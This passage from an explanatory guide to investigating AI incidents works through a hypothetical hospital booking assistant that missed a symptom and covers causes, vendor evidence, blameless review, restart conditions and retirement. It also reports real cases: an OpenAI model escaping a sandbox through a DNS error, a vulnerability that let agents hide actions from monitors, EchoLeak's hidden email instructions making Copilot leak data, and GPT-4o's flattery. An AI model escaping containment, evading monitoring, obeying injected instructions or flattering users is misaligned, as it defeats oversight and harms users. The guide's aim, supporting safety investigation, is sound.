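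| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's message, outside material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The model's written reasoning, its replies and actions, and their times |

The evidence in the last row helps with all three groups. To rerun the failed case, an investigator also needs the exact version of the system, its settings and access to it.

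System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so they can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors are specific to one setting. Cognitive errors come last in the chain. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that agents think as people do. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so an investigator should treat that reasoning as a clue and test it.

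The framework is a proposal, and the paper applies it to one case using only public information. The paper also contains little about the people around an agent. The aviation method behind the framework includes supervision and organisational influences, and a hospital's investigation needs to cover both.

### Why the assistant moved the appointment

Suppose the assistant was still in limited use that Monday, so a nurse on the evening shift should have read every message. The investigator starts with the error closest to the harm. Four different errors could have produced the same polite reply:

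| Step | What may have happened | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The assistant overlooked the words about the chest | Its reasoning mentions only the booking |
| Understanding | It treated the tight chest as the reason for postponing | Its reasoning mentions the chest but no danger |
| Decision | It identified a symptom but gave the booking priority | Its reasoning mentions the rule about nurses, and no alert follows |
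| Action | It tried to alert a nurse and the alert failed | The alert tool's log contains an error |

If the alert failed, a better model would not have helped. The records here point to the second row, which explains what went wrong in the reply but not why it happened that night.

The change logs show two recent changes. The developer had released a new model version, and the vendor had added an instruction to complete booking requests without unnecessary questions. The investigator has the vendor rebuild all four combinations in a test copy and run the man's message 20 times in each. These invented results show how often the assistant missed the symptom:

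| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| New model | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Either change alone does little damage, but together they make the assistant miss the symptom most of the time. The developer may have tested its model without the vendor's instructions, and the vendor may have tested its instructions on the old model, so both could honestly report good results. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company concluded that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

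If the inquiry had concluded only that the model was wrong, the group might have demanded a different model and kept the instruction, which could work just as badly with the new model. Twenty correct answers are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and all 80 runs used the same message, so the investigator should repeat the test with other messages.

"The nurse should have checked" is also true but incomplete. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) attribute risk to the AI system, the clinician who uses it and the institution that deploys it, and stress that harm often comes from how the three interact. They cite evidence that the way a system presents its output affects how likely people are to verify it. At the hospital group, the screen showed the label "routine" above each message. The evening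 nurse had 45 minutes to read 90 messages, or 30 seconds each, about half the time she needed. Her usual colleague was training staff at the third hospital, which had to open on the foundation's schedule.

If the group only reminds the nurse to be careful, the next nurse will see the same screen and have the same 30 seconds. The investigator can keep asking why almost indefinitely, so it is sensible to stop at causes that someone can change. The vendor can withdraw its instruction, the group can hide the label until the nurse has decided for herself, and the foundation can move its deadline.

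### Getting evidence from the producer

Much of this evidence belongs to the vendor or the developer, and it may not last. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers arrange for no storage. This protects patients' privacy, but it can leave an investigator without the model's reasoning. The group keeps the messages and replies for six months, but these alone are not enough to distinguish the first three errors in the table. The group's contract should therefore let it order the vendor to preserve everything about an incident, and the system owner should send that order on the first day.

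An outsider can't judge a repair without evidence of what caused the failure. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they weren't and complied anyway. Each possibility would need a different correction.

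Producers have legitimate secrets, so they need not hand everything over. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. In severe cases, investigators could work on the producer's premises or through a restricted connection. The hospital's investigator mostly needs to watch someone run the old and new versions on messages she chooses, and she rarely needs to see the model's inner workings.

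Even an outside review may end before anyone has checked the repairs. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An agreement with an outside investigator should therefore include a second visit to check the repairs.

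### Blameless review and negligence

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a "blameless post-mortem", a review that reconstructs events and gives each improvement an owner and a deadline, without looking for someone to punish. This is practical because only the evening nurse can explain that she skimmed the messages marked "routine", and she will be reluctant to say so if she could lose her job for it.

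Critics object that this shields negligence. Suppose the log shows that she marked all 90 messages as read within two minutes and then left early. The man's family could fairly ask why a hospital would call that a system problem. Leaving this out would also make for a bad review, because it would recommend a new screen when the nurse had never looked at the existing one.

The best reply is to hold two separate proceedings. The review identifies what the organisation should change and records everything relevant, including the two minutes. A disciplinary panel with different members considers whether someone broke a duty, and gives that person a chance to respond. The panel can usefully ask whether another competent nurse, with the same queue and the same time, would probably have missed the message too. If so, punishing this nurse would do little to protect future patients.

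Keeping the review and the panel separate depends on what information they share. Both can use the logs, which exist regardless of what the nurse says. Her interview should stay with the review unless it reveals deliberate harm or falsified records. As a result, the panel will sometimes know less than the reviewers and may clear someone who was careless. That is a real drawback, but interviews in which nobody admits anything would probably be worse. Courts in some countries can also order a hospital to hand over interview notes, so the investigator must not promise more secrecy than the law allows.

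A blameless review should not excuse organisations either. Hashimoto and colleagues note that developers may also be liable if they design a system badly or don't warn users of its dangers, and hospitals may be liable if they introduce or supervise it carelessly. A hospital that disciplines the nurse without asking who gave her 90 messages excuses the more powerful party.

### Conditions for switching the assistant back on

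The group can base its restart decision on a short safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The assistant was first approved on evidence that it worked. The argument for restart also has to explain why the failure won't recur, or why it would do little harm if it did.

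| Condition | For the missed message | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has established or bounded the cause | The new model and the new instruction fail together | Investigator |
| The correction works on the failed case and on others | Tests on old, new and ordinary messages | A nurse and a tester from outside the vendor |
| Affected people have information and help | Staff have contacted every patient whose message the assistant may have missed | Patient safety office |
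| The assistant returns in limited form | One hospital, with a nurse reading everything | System owner |
| Monitoring is closer than before | New cases in the nightly test, and an automatic hold after one miss | System owner |
| A named person accepts the remaining risk | A signed page with the evidence and the open questions | Committee chair, after a vote |

When nobody can find the cause, the group may still be able to contain the fault by showing that it appears only under certain conditions and then excluding them. The group needs to test whether the fault is in fact limited to those conditions. For example, if the assistant fails only when a message combines a booking with something else, it could answer parking questions while a nurse takes every message about a booking.

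The vendor could pass a test on the man's message just by adding "tight chest" to a list of warning words. The nurse should therefore write perhaps 100 new messages that mix bookings with symptoms, and the vendor shouldn't see them beforehand. If the assistant catches all of them, its miss rate on messages of that kind is probably below 3%. The assistant also has to repeat the nightly test on the 300 stored urgent messages. It has to be tested on a week of ordinary messages too, because a correction that sends every message to a nurse would catch every emergency, but the nurses would soon be skimming again.

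The group should tell patients what happened without waiting for the full explanation. The man needs to know that software moved his appointment, that the group has stopped it and whom he can call. He may also need an early appointment with a cardiologist and repayment of his travel costs, and the group should offer these without asking him to give up any claim. His account is also evidence, and if he says that he first spent 40 minutes waiting on the telephone, the inquiry has found another cause. Making calls to patients a condition of restart is useful because they are easy to postpone once the assistant is running again.

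A limited reopening proves less than people tend to think. One hospital receives about 250 messages a week, of which five are urgent. If the system misses none of the ten urgent messages in a fortnight, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. Most of the evidence on misses therefore has to come from the tests, while the fortnight shows whether alerts arrive and whether nurses have time to read them. Perez points out that access to Claude Fable 5 was also restored in stages, based on evidence, a process that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover.

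The chair should sign the restart decision herself, because a committee can restart a system without any member feeling responsible. She should also write down what would make her stop the assistant again. Whoever suspended it should have a chance to object before she signs, and neither the vendor nor the foundation should set the restart date. If the stop was needless, for example because a clerk misread the calendar, and a second person confirms this, the manager on call should be able to restart the assistant within the hour. Staff will hesitate to stop a system that takes three weeks to bring back.

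### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work three times between July and September 2026. Two of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face intrusion | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A decision on each workload that it could safely resume | Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes |
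| August, announced on the 18th | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Tougher research environments and wider monitoring | The largest planned run and many workloads were still on hold at the announcement |
| 20 September | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Stronger containment | Work resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |

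The first two rows follow OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI wanted to do smaller training runs before the largest one, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It moved safety research to the new environments before other work. It also adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. A hospital could copy this rule. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

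These were sensible steps, but the August post mostly lists work to do. It doesn't specify any test result that would have kept training on hold, so an outsider can't check whether OpenAI met its own conditions.

OpenAI has ended the September pause, which began after a model exploited an error in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and got out of an environment that should have been offline. During the investigation, OpenAI had teams of its most capable models look for other ways out. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. OpenAI had kept some connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents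 found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If the company had fixed only the DNS error, it would have restarted with those weaknesses still in place.

OpenAI itself judged that it was ready. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. It is unclear who approved the October restart.

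The timing also made outside scrutiny difficult. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed now cover large-scale attempts by its own agents to break out. Models will train offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't specify what those safeguards would be.

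The 11-day pause may have been long enough. OpenAI knew which error had let the model out, searched for others and restarted with tighter limits, which is more than many organisations would do. The weakness is that OpenAI bore the cost of each day's delay and also decided when to restart, much as if the vendor in the hospital case could approve the restart.

### When to retire the system

Some systems should stay off after a failure. Before retiring the assistant, though, the hospital group should compare it with handling messages by hand, because people also miss messages. For 1,000 messages a week, nurses need about 17 hours to check for danger and clerks need about 67 hours to answer. If a nurse permanently reads every message, the assistant can still save most of the clerks' time, so keeping it under full review is often better than retiring it, provided the nurses do read everything.

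Retiring the assistant is the better choice when that review no longer works, for instance if nurses keep skimming despite enough time and a better screen. It is also better if the same serious fault returns after two repairs and nobody can determine how far it extends, or if the vendor won't supply the evidence needed to explain a death. Two repairs is an arbitrary limit, but the committee should set some limit before the first restart, because after a third failure the vendor will have another correction ready and the staff who spent a year introducing the assistant will want to try it.

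Neither the money already spent nor the unspent part of the foundation's grant is a reason to continue. The group can also retire just one function. If the assistant can't reliably separate symptoms from bookings, patients could choose a new appointment from a simple online calendar, with no free text for software to misclassify. The clerks would answer the remaining messages themselves.
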